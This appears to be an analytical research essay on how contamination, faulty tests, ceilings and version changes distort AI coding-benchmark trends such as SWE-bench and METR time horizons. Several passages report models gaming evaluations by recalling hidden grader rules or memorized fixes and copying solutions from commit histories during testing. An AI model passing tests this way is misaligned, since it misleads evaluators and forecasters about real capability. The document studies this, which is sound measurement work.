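The edited tasks are the best evidence that K3.1 Pro remembered the hidden rules, since a model that was guessing from the task description would have changed its guess. The model also listed the four vocal ranges that a hidden test enforced when it had to harmonize a tune in the style of a Bach chorale, but this is weaker evidence because harmony textbooks give conventional ranges for the four voices. A habit of second-guessing the grader isn't enough to produce the hidden rules. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, a company's blog post about its biology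 benchmarks, describes K3 constantly referring to a "grader", even on tasks that had none, yet K3 almost never stated Terminal-Bench's hidden rules.

Neither study measured how many points the recalled rules were worth, but the formula gives a rough estimate. If both models would solve 60% of the tasks without recall, and knowing the hidden rule guaranteed success, the replication's extra 12.7 percentage points of recall would add about 5 points to the gain from K3 to K3.1 Pro. If knowing the rule raised success only to 80%, the extra recall would add about 2.5 points. Schaeffer and Räuker's original rates would give about 9 points in the first case. The true effect could be smaller, because a task may have many other checks, or larger, because a model can follow a remembered rule without stating it. Terminal-Bench 4.0 also leaves out tasks that were saturated in earlier versions, and recall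 is worth more on the harder tasks that remain.

Moonshot AI doesn't appear to have answered the findings publicly.

### A benchmark on which recall came to matter less

On SWE-bench Verified, the evidence points the other way, at least since 2024. Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks is a real bug in an open-source Python project, and the project's own fix has usually been public for years. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, estimated which of those fixes a given model had probably seen. Their method has two steps:

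1. They give the model the beginnings of code snippets from a project and count how often it completes them with the right rare word. Many hits suggest that the project was in the training data.
2. They check whether the bug's fix, or an equivalent one, was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. If it was, they count the task as contaminated for that model.

The method separated contaminated from clean tasks with an AUC of about 0.9 on three open models with known training data (a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5). The researchers then applied it to leaderboard results and reported that the "discrepancy" in models' scores fell from 42.5% in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025.

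The discrepancy is the relative drop from a model's score on all 500 tasks to its score on the tasks judged clean. GPT-4 fixed 112 of 500 bugs, or 22.4%, but only 17 of 132 clean ones, or 12.9%. That drop of 9.5 percentage points is 42.5% of its full score. Each discrepancy figure describes a single model. The 5.2% is for Doubao-Seed, and the other 2025 models on the list had discrepancies of 8.7% to 14.7%.

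The next table is calculated from the researchers' counts. The last column shows how much recall would explain the gap, using the recall formula with the clean score as a and r = 1.

| Model | Release | All tasks | Clean tasks | Gap in points | Relative drop | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 9.5 | 42.5% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 13.9 | 29.4% | 21% |
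| Doubao-Seed | May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 4.1 | 5.2% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 7.4 | 10.3% | 21% |

The relative drop is much smaller for the two 2025 models than for GPT-4, partly because their denominators are larger. In points, the gap was widest for GPT-4o and narrower for both 2025 models. The implied share of recalled tasks is higher for all three later models than for GPT-4. The benefit of recall shrank most, since GPT-5 can fix many of the bugs it might have memorized. This agrees with the researchers' reading that newer models generalize better. Better generalization doesn't imply less exposure to the test, so this reading is compatible with OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated".

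The score on all tasks rose by 24.8 points from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and by 24.6 from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The intervals are 14 and 15 months long, so progress looks steady. On the clean tasks, the gains were 20.5 and 31.1 points. If the clean scores are right, contamination steepened the trend up to GPT-4o and flattened it afterwards, and a chart of the published scores would hide an acceleration. The evidence for the acceleration is weak, because each clean score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, which is enough to produce such a pattern by chance, and because the leaderboard entries used different scaffolds.

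Difficulty accounts for some of the gap. Bugs that take a skilled person one to four hours make up 8% of the benchmark but 14% of Doubao-Seed's clean tasks. Reweighting the clean results to match the full benchmark's difficulty mix reduces the gap from 9.5 to 7.4 points for GPT-4 and from 4.1 to 1.2 for Doubao-Seed. The implied k becomes 9% for GPT-4, 18% for GPT-4o, 5% for Doubao-Seed and 13% for GPT-5. These values are too uneven to support a claim that recall steadily rises or falls over time.

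The researchers also report drops of more than 20% for the top ten entries on one-to-four-hour bugs. There are only 42 such bugs, and 21 or 25 of them are clean, depending on the entry. One of the Claude 4 Sonnet entries fixed 14 of the 42 (33%) and 6 of its 25 clean ones (24%), a relative drop of 28%. Two more clean fixes would have almost erased that drop.

On the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark with 128 tasks, the decline over time is much less clear. The relative drop was 43.7% for GPT-4o, 9.9% for OpenAI's o1 and 55.9% for Llama 4, the newest of the three. Llama 4's figure is based on 4 fixes among 58 clean tasks.

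### What the discrepancy misses

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover bug reports or discussions that describe a fix in words. It also misses fixes that a model saw in an older copy of a project, if somebody removed or rewrote them before the cutoff. In a large public collection of code, they found such cases for about 3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

A more serious gap for measuring trends is that the method tests for exposure through the projects' code but not through the benchmark itself. Benchmarks of this kind include the reference fix for every task. A model trained on the benchmark's files would have seen the "clean" fixes along with the others, and would probably do about equally well on both. The discrepancy would then be close to zero, as it would be for a model that had memorized nothing. A falling discrepancy could therefore reflect either better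 generalization or more thorough contamination.

The method also can't distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. The projects were so popular that the first step found them in the training data of every closed model. The second step depends only on the cutoff date, which the researchers assumed to be three months before release when the developer hadn't published it. Doubao-Seed, Claude 4 and Qwen3-Coder all ended up with 174 clean tasks. They would have had the same number even if one developer had removed every benchmark fix from its training data and another had trained on the fixes repeatedly.

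Wu and colleagues argue that the benchmarks still reflect genuine progress, because models with higher reported scores lose less when contaminated tasks are removed. Their data strongly support the claim that models have improved. GPT-5 fixed 64.4% of its clean bugs and GPT-4 fixed 12.9%, a difference that no plausible error in the method would eliminate. However, the data are consistent with a wide range of rates of improvement.

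### Practice without leaked answers

Training a model on tasks similar to a benchmark's can raise its score even if the model recalls none of the benchmark's tasks. This raises a, the success rate on unseen tasks, rather than k, so marking leaked items wrong doesn't remove the gain from the score.

The effect on a trend can be large. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) found that newer models led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, but no significant lead remained after every model received the same task-related training. Such training helps most when a model has had little of it before, so it should close a lead that came from earlier task-related training but not one that came from broader ability.

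The experiment undermines the claim that newer models got more general ability out of the same compute. On these two tests, most or all of the apparent gain came from preparing for the test. This doesn't mean that models had stopped improving, because developers were also building larger models. The experiment held compute fixed, so it didn't measure the gains from extra compute.

Whether this is an error depends on what the trend is meant to measure. A newer model trained on school arithmetic is better at school arithmetic, so someone who needs a model for that purpose can rely on the 19 points, but a forecaster can't assume they show progress in reasoning.

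Those results describe base models from 2024 and earlier, on tests where the best models now score about the same. Wang and Heckel found the same pattern in reasoning models in 2026, though models trained on a stronger model's answers kept part of their lead. Practice still inflates comparisons, but the share of a gain it explains varies by training method, so that share can't be estimated from the 2024 figures.

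### Altered coding tasks

For coding agents, the closest equivalent is MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo (2026). Each of its 89 altered DeepSWE tasks has a change that a model relying on the original would get wrong, such as a new requirement for lowercase filenames. The reference solutions and tests change to match. DeepSWE should have been hard to contaminate. According to the research group Epoch AI, its 113 tasks are original work that nobody submitted to the software projects they concern, so the solutions weren't in those projects' public code.

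In the replication by Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 13.3 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 15.8, so Kimi's lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5. The replication used 89 tasks, with four attempts at each original and two at each altered version, so a 2.5-point change in the lead could easily be chance.

The drops are too large to dismiss as noise, but they show at most that each model's original score is too high. They don't show whether the slope of the trend is wrong, because neither model's predecessor was tested on both versions. If Kimi K3 would also have lost 15.8 points, the gain from K3 to K3.1 Pro would be the same on the altered tasks as on the originals. If K3 would have lost only 5, the original tasks exaggerate the gain by 10.8 points. An altered benchmark provides evidence about a slope only when testers run at least two model generations on both versions.

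### Rankings and rates

Defenders of public benchmarks can point out that contamination rarely changes which model scores higher. Wu and colleagues' figures for SWE-bench Verified support this. Their 15 models rank in almost the same order on clean tasks as on all 500 tasks. The only change is that Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which were less than a point apart, swap places.

This follows from the recall formula. If two models recall the same share of the tasks, the one with more ability always scores higher. If their recall differs, the more able model still scores higher as long as the difference in ability is large enough. Models released over two and a half years differ by 50 points or more, so uneven recall is unlikely to reverse their order.

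Contamination can reverse a small difference, as when a model that solves 60% of unseen tasks and recalls 20% of the benchmark scores 68.0, ahead of a better model at 67.7. ERNIE-5.5-Flash's first place among four base models is also uncertain, because its rank depends on how one treats the items it recited. Successive releases are often only a few points apart, so the order is least certain in the comparisons that developers make at launch.

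Contamination can distort the measured rate of progress even when it preserves the order of the models. A ranking shows only which score is higher, so it doesn't change when the gaps between scores grow or shrink without reversing. GPT-4o and GPT-5 keep their relative order on the clean tasks, but the gain between them is 24.6 points on the full benchmark and 31.1 on the clean part.

In a larger example, Cognition tested six models on the old and new versions of its coding benchmark (*FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026).

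| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Apart from SWE-2, which drops from third place to last, the models keep their order. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon grows from 7.1 points to 19.2. Contamination is at most part of the reason, since the new tasks are also harder, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average. But the example shows that the gaps between models can change a lot even when their order mostly stays the same. Someone who treated those two models as successive points on a trend would report nearly three times as much progress on the new version as on the old one.

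The difference matters most when someone extrapolates. In the example where recall rises from 5% to 20%, the newer model ranks first on both reported score and underlying ability, but the two trends lead to different forecasts. The reported score reaches 72.8 and appears to grow by 10.8 points per generation, a pace at which it would reach 90 within two more generations. The underlying ability is 66 and grows by 6 points per generation, so it would need four.

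## Ceilings and faulty tasks

A score that rises from 72.8% by 10.8 points per generation would reach 105% after three more generations. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains must shrink by then, even if ability keeps growing at the same pace. They shrink sooner if some tasks are faulty and reject correct answers.

### Why equal progress earns fewer points

A 5-point gain on a benchmark removes a tenth of a model's errors when the score rises from 50% to 55%, but half of them when it rises from 90% to 95%. Although the two gains look the same size on a chart, a person who has to find and fix the model's failures would notice the second much more.

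The next table shows results for a series of models whose odds of success (tasks solved per task failed) double with each generation. The last two columns show the same models' results on a benchmark where 16% of the tasks reject correct answers.

| Generation | Odds on sound tasks | Score, all tasks sound | Gain | Score, 16% faulty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50.0 | | 42.0 | |
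| 2 | 2 to 1 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 56.0 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 4 to 1 | 80.0 | 13.3 | 67.2 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 8 to 1 | 88.9 | 8.9 | 74.7 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 16 to 1 | 94.1 | 5.2 | 79.1 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 32 to 1 | 97.0 | 2.9 | 81.5 | 2.4 |

Every generation improves by the same factor, but the gain shrinks from 16.7 points to 2.9 points. Someone who saw only the last three scores on the faulty benchmark would probably report that progress was stalling just above 80%.

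Odds are only one convenient scale without a ceiling, and real ability may not grow by a constant factor on it. Odds also become unreliable as scores approach 100%. At 97% on 500 tasks, only 15 failures remain, so the standard error of the score is about a quarter of the failure rate.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the same problem task by task. In their model, a task's power to separate the best systems is φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the task's difficulty, c is the ability of the best systems, and z is how far contamination or targeted training has made the task predictable. The function φ peaks at zero, so a task separates models best when its difficulty matches their ability. They assume this rather than measure it, but it's hard to dispute at the extremes, since a task that every model solves can't rank them. Two models that each solve 95% of 500 tasks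 can differ on at most 50 of them.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the highest attainable score below 100%, because a model loses points for answering those questions correctly. On coding benchmarks, faulty tests can have the same effect.

SWE-bench gives a model a bug report and the project's code, but not the tests. The model passes only if its change makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the others. Some of the original tests rejected correct fixes, and some reports were too vague to act on. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to fix these problems. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which it described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* as "verified to be non-problematic".

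By early 2026, the top score had moved only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible, so it audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on February 23, reports material flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

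- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, meaning they enforced a detail that the task description never mentioned. In one task from the project pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution with a different function name fails.
- 18.8% had tests that were too wide, meaning they checked for behavior outside the description. One task from the project SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
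- 5.1% had other faults.

That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them fairly, the attainable maximum would be about 83.6%.

The share of removable failures that a model eliminates is (S₂ − S₁)/(C − S₁), where S₁ is the earlier score, S₂ is the later score and C is the attainable maximum. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% eliminated 24% of these failures if C is 100%, but 69% if C is 83.6%. Scores could therefore have risen slowly over the six months because few removable failures were left.

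The 83.6% figure may be too high, because OpenAI didn't review the other 362 tasks and some of them may also be unfair. It may also be too low, because the reviewers described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

### What the models remembered

OpenAI suspected that GPT-5.2 was relying on memory. The tests for one of the 31 tasks, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

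To look for recall more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received each task's description, official fix and tests. It then had 15 turns to draw out any memorized details from the other model, and could change its approach after each answer. One judge model rated how much new detail the answers contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions.

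All three models reproduced task-specific material, but OpenAI's published examples vary in how strongly they suggest prior exposure. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and wrote out details of both the description and the fix, which is hard to explain unless it had seen the task before. GPT-5.2 received a fragment about missing usernames and wrote the exact condition used in the fix, including a check for missing passwords that the fragment didn't mention.

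Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, but that comment was in the project's code before the official fix, which deleted it. A model could therefore have learned the comment without seeing the fix, and would have access to it during the test anyway.

The post gives examples and no count of recalled tasks, so it can't show whether newer models recalled more.

### Scores above the implied ceiling

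Scores later rose above the plateau. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June 2026, Anthropic reports SWE-bench Verified scores of 95.0% for Fable 5 and 95.5% for Mythos 5. Mythos Preview, from April, had reached 93.9%. Even if Mythos 5 solved all 418 tasks that OpenAI hadn't found flawed, it must also have passed about 60 of the 82 flawed ones.

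Some of those tasks may have been fairer than the reviewers thought. Models may also have memorized the fixes, or become better at guessing what hidden tests check. *Section 6*, an outside summary of the capabilities chapter in Mythos Preview's system card, reports that the model's SWE-bench gains held at every threshold of Anthropic's memorization filter. That counts against memorization as the main cause of the jump, but the filter removes only the memorization it detects, and it doesn't address guessing. Some guessing is a real skill, since a good engineer can often infer an unstated requirement from a project's conventions.

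OpenAI concluded in February that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development. That conclusion was too strong if it meant a higher score carried no information. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also had scores on tests where results were further below the maximum, including Mercor's coding benchmark, APEX-SWE. The APEX-SWE figures come from Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), and the others from Anthropic's system card.

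| Benchmark | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Gain in points | Failures removed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6% | 95.0% | 6.4 | 56% | 2.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2% | 80.0% | 10.8 | 35% | 1.8 |
| APEX-SWE | 45.3% | 65.5% | 20.2 | 37% | 2.3 |
| FrontierCode Main (pass rate) | 37.3% | 48.8% | 11.5 | 18% | 1.6 |
| FrontierCode Diamond (pass rate) | 14.5% | 30.2% | 15.7 | 18% | 2.6 |

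Of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified shows the smallest gain in points but the largest proportional drop in failures. The odds of success grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 on every benchmark, including SWE-bench Verified, so its 6.4-point gain is at least compatible with a large improvement that the ceiling compressed. Mercor called the 20-point gain on APEX-SWE the largest jump it had recorded on that benchmark between consecutive frontier releases.

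Converting scores to an unbounded scale doesn't solve the problem of an unknown ceiling. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos system card preview*, one reader estimated time horizons from SWE-bench Verified scores and the time each task takes people. The estimate rose from 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8%, to 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9%. METR cautions about its own measurements above 16 hours.

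The commenter had never published the method because, without a known saturation point, the result "could really be anything". Odds are also sensitive to the attainable maximum. Between those two scores, they grow by a factor of 3.7 if the maximum is 100% and 8.4 if it's 96%.

### The move to SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI advised developers to report SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that Scale AI had released the previous September. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 projects. The researchers chose public projects with copyleft licenses, which require derived works to stay open, hoping that AI companies would keep such code out of their training data. Using its recall probe, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

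Deng and colleagues also tried to prevent unfair tests by having people add a list of requirements to each task and, where needed, the function names used in the tests. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to tests rejecting valid solutions, but the requirements probably also helped the models understand the tasks, which would explain part of the drop. Even so, a score can evidently triple when the task states what the grader will check.

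OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that top scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates the audit to July 2026.

The audit's automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 tasks, and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

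OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. The first two, overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, correspond to the narrow and wide tests of the February audit. The third is a misleading prompt, which points the model toward the wrong behavior. The fourth, low-coverage tests, is the only type that makes a task easier to pass than it should be, because the tests barely check the requested feature and an incomplete fix can pass.

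### How 80.3% can exceed the share of sound tasks

If a third of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and no broken ones scores about 66%. The reported 80.3% is possible because models can pass some broken tasks.

The engineers counted 482 sound tasks and 249 broken ones. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Low-coverage tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, at least 36 of its passes were on tasks with strict tests, missing requirements or misleading prompts. The agents' lower count of broken tasks reduces that minimum to 26. Low-coverage tests alone therefore can't explain the score, even if the model solved every sound task.

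A model can pass an overly strict test by happening to choose the detail the test enforces. For example, it might choose `get_annotation` because that is a natural name for a function that gets an annotation. The model can also pass by recalling the official solution, a possibility developers had begun to acknowledge. Ganhotra quotes a note on SWE-bench Pro in OpenAI's April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5, which mentions "evidence of memorization". In a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release, Anthropic says its memorization screens flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

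The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories during testing. Testers can prevent this kind of contamination by deleting commits made after the task's starting point before a run, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes for that benchmark.

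### How much of the eight-month rise was progress

OpenAI doesn't name the models behind the first and last figures in the rise. The first matches GPT-5's score at medium reasoning effort in Deng and colleagues' paper, and the last matches Mythos 5's score in Anthropic's system card. GPT-5 had a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task. At high effort, it scored 25.9% under those limits but 41.8% in the paper's main results.

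Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the public leaderboard, lists the same 41.8% and, except for some grayed-out entries, reports results from runs of up to 250 turns without a cost cap. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, the project's own page, gives 36.3% for an initial run of GPT-5 at high effort with the looser limits. GPT-5's score ranges from 23.3% to 41.8% across these results, depending on the effort setting and the run, although the model itself did not change.

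Scale AI also changed the benchmark in February 2026, removing some unit tests, including outdated ones that required the year to be 2025. Correct solutions would presumably have failed those tests from the start of 2026. Removing them can only have made the affected tasks easier to pass.

The engineers' count gives a rough idea of how much the faulty tasks obscure. The table assumes that GPT-5 passed anywhere from none to all of the low-coverage tasks, and no other broken ones. For Mythos 5, the range runs from the fewest broken tasks it could have passed, given its score, to all of them.

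| Starting score for GPT-5 | Reported rise | GPT-5 on sound tasks | Mythos 5 on sound tasks | Possible rise on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.3% (medium effort, tight limits) | 57.0 | 21–35% | 70–100% | 35–79 |
| 41.8% (high effort, main results) | 38.5 | 49–63% | 70–100% | 7–51 |

The extremes are unlikely. A rise of only 7 points would require Mythos 5 to pass every broken task while failing 30% of the sound ones. So the models clearly improved, as the gains on APEX-SWE and FrontierCode also suggest. But a forecaster who needs a rate can learn very little from "23.3% to 80.3% in eight months", because the true gain on sound tasks could plausibly be half that size or somewhat larger.

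Rescoring both models on the sound tasks would narrow the range. Outsiders can't do this because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published its findings without the labels for individual tasks. OpenAI did release its reviewers' annotations for the original SWE-bench in 2024.

Scale AI also holds back 858 tasks from other public projects to check for overfitting. If scores on these tasks had risen as fast as scores on the public tasks, recall of the public tasks would be an unlikely explanation for the rise. However, the same process produced the held-out tasks, so they may well have faulty tests too.

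### Audits that start from failures

The February audit examined only tasks that o3 often failed. That is an efficient way to find tests that reject correct work, but it almost guarantees that reviewers miss tests that accept incorrect work, because models pass those. The 59.4% figure therefore applies only to the tasks o3 often failed, not to the whole benchmark. The implied ceiling of 83.6% also doesn't account for points that models gained from weak tests.

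A random sample gave different results. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI's February post, audited 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks with help from Claude. Lenient tests were among the most common problems. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one, so neither checks this. The audit also found the worst kind of strict fault, a task whose tests require a wrong answer. They expect "is not one of" to be false for a number that isn't on the list.

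Repairing only one kind of fault can make scores less accurate. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks reject every solution, 10 accept every solution, and 80 are sound. An older model solves 50% of the sound tasks and a newer one solves 90%.

| | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks only | 50.0 | 90.0 | 40.0 |
| All 100 tasks | 50.0 | 82.0 | 32.0 |
| After removing the tasks that nobody can pass | 55.6 | 91.1 | 35.6 |

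The older model's original score happened to be right because the two kinds of fault canceled out. Removing the impossible tasks brings the measured gain closer to its true value but inflates both models' scores. Auditors who checked only failures would find the 10 impossible tasks but miss the other kind of fault, so they would report the benchmark as clean once those tasks were removed.

Selecting tasks by one model's failures also affects that model's place in a trend. If the flawed tasks are deleted from SWE-bench Verified, o3 loses few passes, while a successor that had passed many of those tasks loses more, so the measured gain between the two models shrinks. The smaller gain is more accurate if the successor passed by recalling the fixes, but it understates the improvement if the successor worked out what the project needed.

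OpenAI's July audit was less one-sided, since its filter covered the whole public set and low-coverage tests were one of the fault categories. The two reviews disagreed most on that category. Engineers named low-coverage tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' review did so in 4.1%. If automated review tends to overlook weak tests, the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag probably contain more of them, and models have been gaining points on those too.

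### How fast benchmarks saturate

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation on 29 of them. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models' scores are indistinguishable but not near the ceiling. A stagnated benchmark may start to separate models again when a new method arrives.

Their index doesn't fully capture this distinction. It is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error, so a value near 1 means that the top five are bunched together. Since the researchers use the best observed score as the ceiling, five models bunched at 30% can count as highly saturated.

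The standard error is also unusually large. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating, the researchers replace the number of tasks with its square root, so 500 tasks count as about 22. A benchmark of that size with top scores around 80% counts as highly saturated if the best five models are within about 7 points of each other, whereas the ordinary standard error would require them to be within 1.5 points. When the researchers used the full number of tasks instead, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their ranking barely changed. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of what share are saturated.

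The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Many benchmarks evidently stop separating top models early. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly a result of the formula, because more tasks mean a smaller standard error. Benchmarks with private test sets were no less saturated, though the sample had only four.

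In 2026, new versions of the leading coding benchmarks came out within months of the old ones. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in June. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 led on version 3.0 with 43.5%, and by October 27 Cognition was using version 4.0 for comparison. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 that day, writing that most coding benchmarks "tend to be saturated quickly". The best score it listed on the previous version was 54.6%, so Cognition introduced harder tasks long before models had saturated the old ones.

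## What happens to a trend when the benchmark changes version

Maintainers change a benchmark when models saturate it or an audit turns up faulty tasks, and they often keep its name. A model's score can then move although the model hasn't changed. Benchmarks change in five main ways, and 2026 has examples of each:

- Maintainers add or remove tasks. In January, METR added 73 tasks to the suite behind its time horizons and removed 15, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*.
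- They correct answers or tests. In February, Scale AI deleted SWE-bench Pro tests that required the year to be 2025, so the same fix could fail in January and pass in March.
- An evaluator reports only a subset. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all of METR's tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the roughly 15% that are public.
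- The tasks come from a window of dates that moves forward. OpenAI's new edition of ExploitBench uses vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. If OpenAI renewed it every few months, each generation of models would face different tasks.
- A largely new benchmark takes over an old name. Artificial Analysis did this with its Intelligence Index, which took GPT-6 Astra's score from 61 to 53.

A few tasks can move a result. The drop for Opus 4.6 comes almost entirely from four public tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, succeeded in 0 to 50% of its attempts at these tasks, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. When METR leaves out the public tasks, the horizon for Opus 4.6, then the top point of the trend, falls by about three quarters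 of a doubling, while most other models' horizons move by only 5 to 10%.

A benchmark's name alone doesn't identify a measurement. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, mixes two versions of the same benchmark. It lists Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1) as the current version, and when TH1.1 launched, it gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes. But an answer further down the page gives GPT-5 "around 2 hours and 17 minutes" (137 minutes), which matches the estimate from the original version, TH1. A version number may not be enough either. METR's correction of a statistical mistake in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, but the label stayed TH1.1. Anyone quoting a horizon should give the version and the date of the estimate.

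### How METR computes a time horizon

METR arrives at a doubling time in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 have no usable human times, so METR relies on an expert's value for those.
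2. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length.
4. METR plots the horizons of frontier models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend, whose steepness gives the doubling time.

The curve in the third step is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

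where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers that METR fits separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 120 minutes and β is 1, the model should succeed 80% of the time on 30-minute tasks and 20% of the time on 8-hour tasks.

Many tasks belong to families of similar ones, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight. It gets confidence intervals by repeating the fit on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts.

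A model's time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. Suppose METR switches to harder tasks, and the model in the example now solves 40% of 2-hour tasks instead of 50%, with its odds of success falling by the same factor at every other length. Its horizon drops from 120 minutes to 80. If every model's horizon dropped by a third, the doubling time would stay the same. A new version changes the doubling time only if it changes the horizons of weak and strong models by different factors.

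### From Time Horizon 1 to 1.1

METR published TH1 in March 2025 with 170 tasks and found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. By the end of that year, the suite had too few long tasks for the best models. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate.

TH1.1 has 228 tasks, and the number that take a person 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Of the changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time and 13 got both. METR usually removed or modified tasks because of confusing instructions, scoring errors or openings for cheating. If all 53 changed tasks came from the old suite, only 102 tasks carried over unchanged, which is less than half of the new suite.

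METR also switched its testing software from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

Running a model on both the old and the new version is a bridging run, and it shows how far the version alone moves the result. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed extensive changes to their scaffolds, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. METR's comparison includes these seven models, with horizons in minutes and 95% intervals in brackets:

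| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
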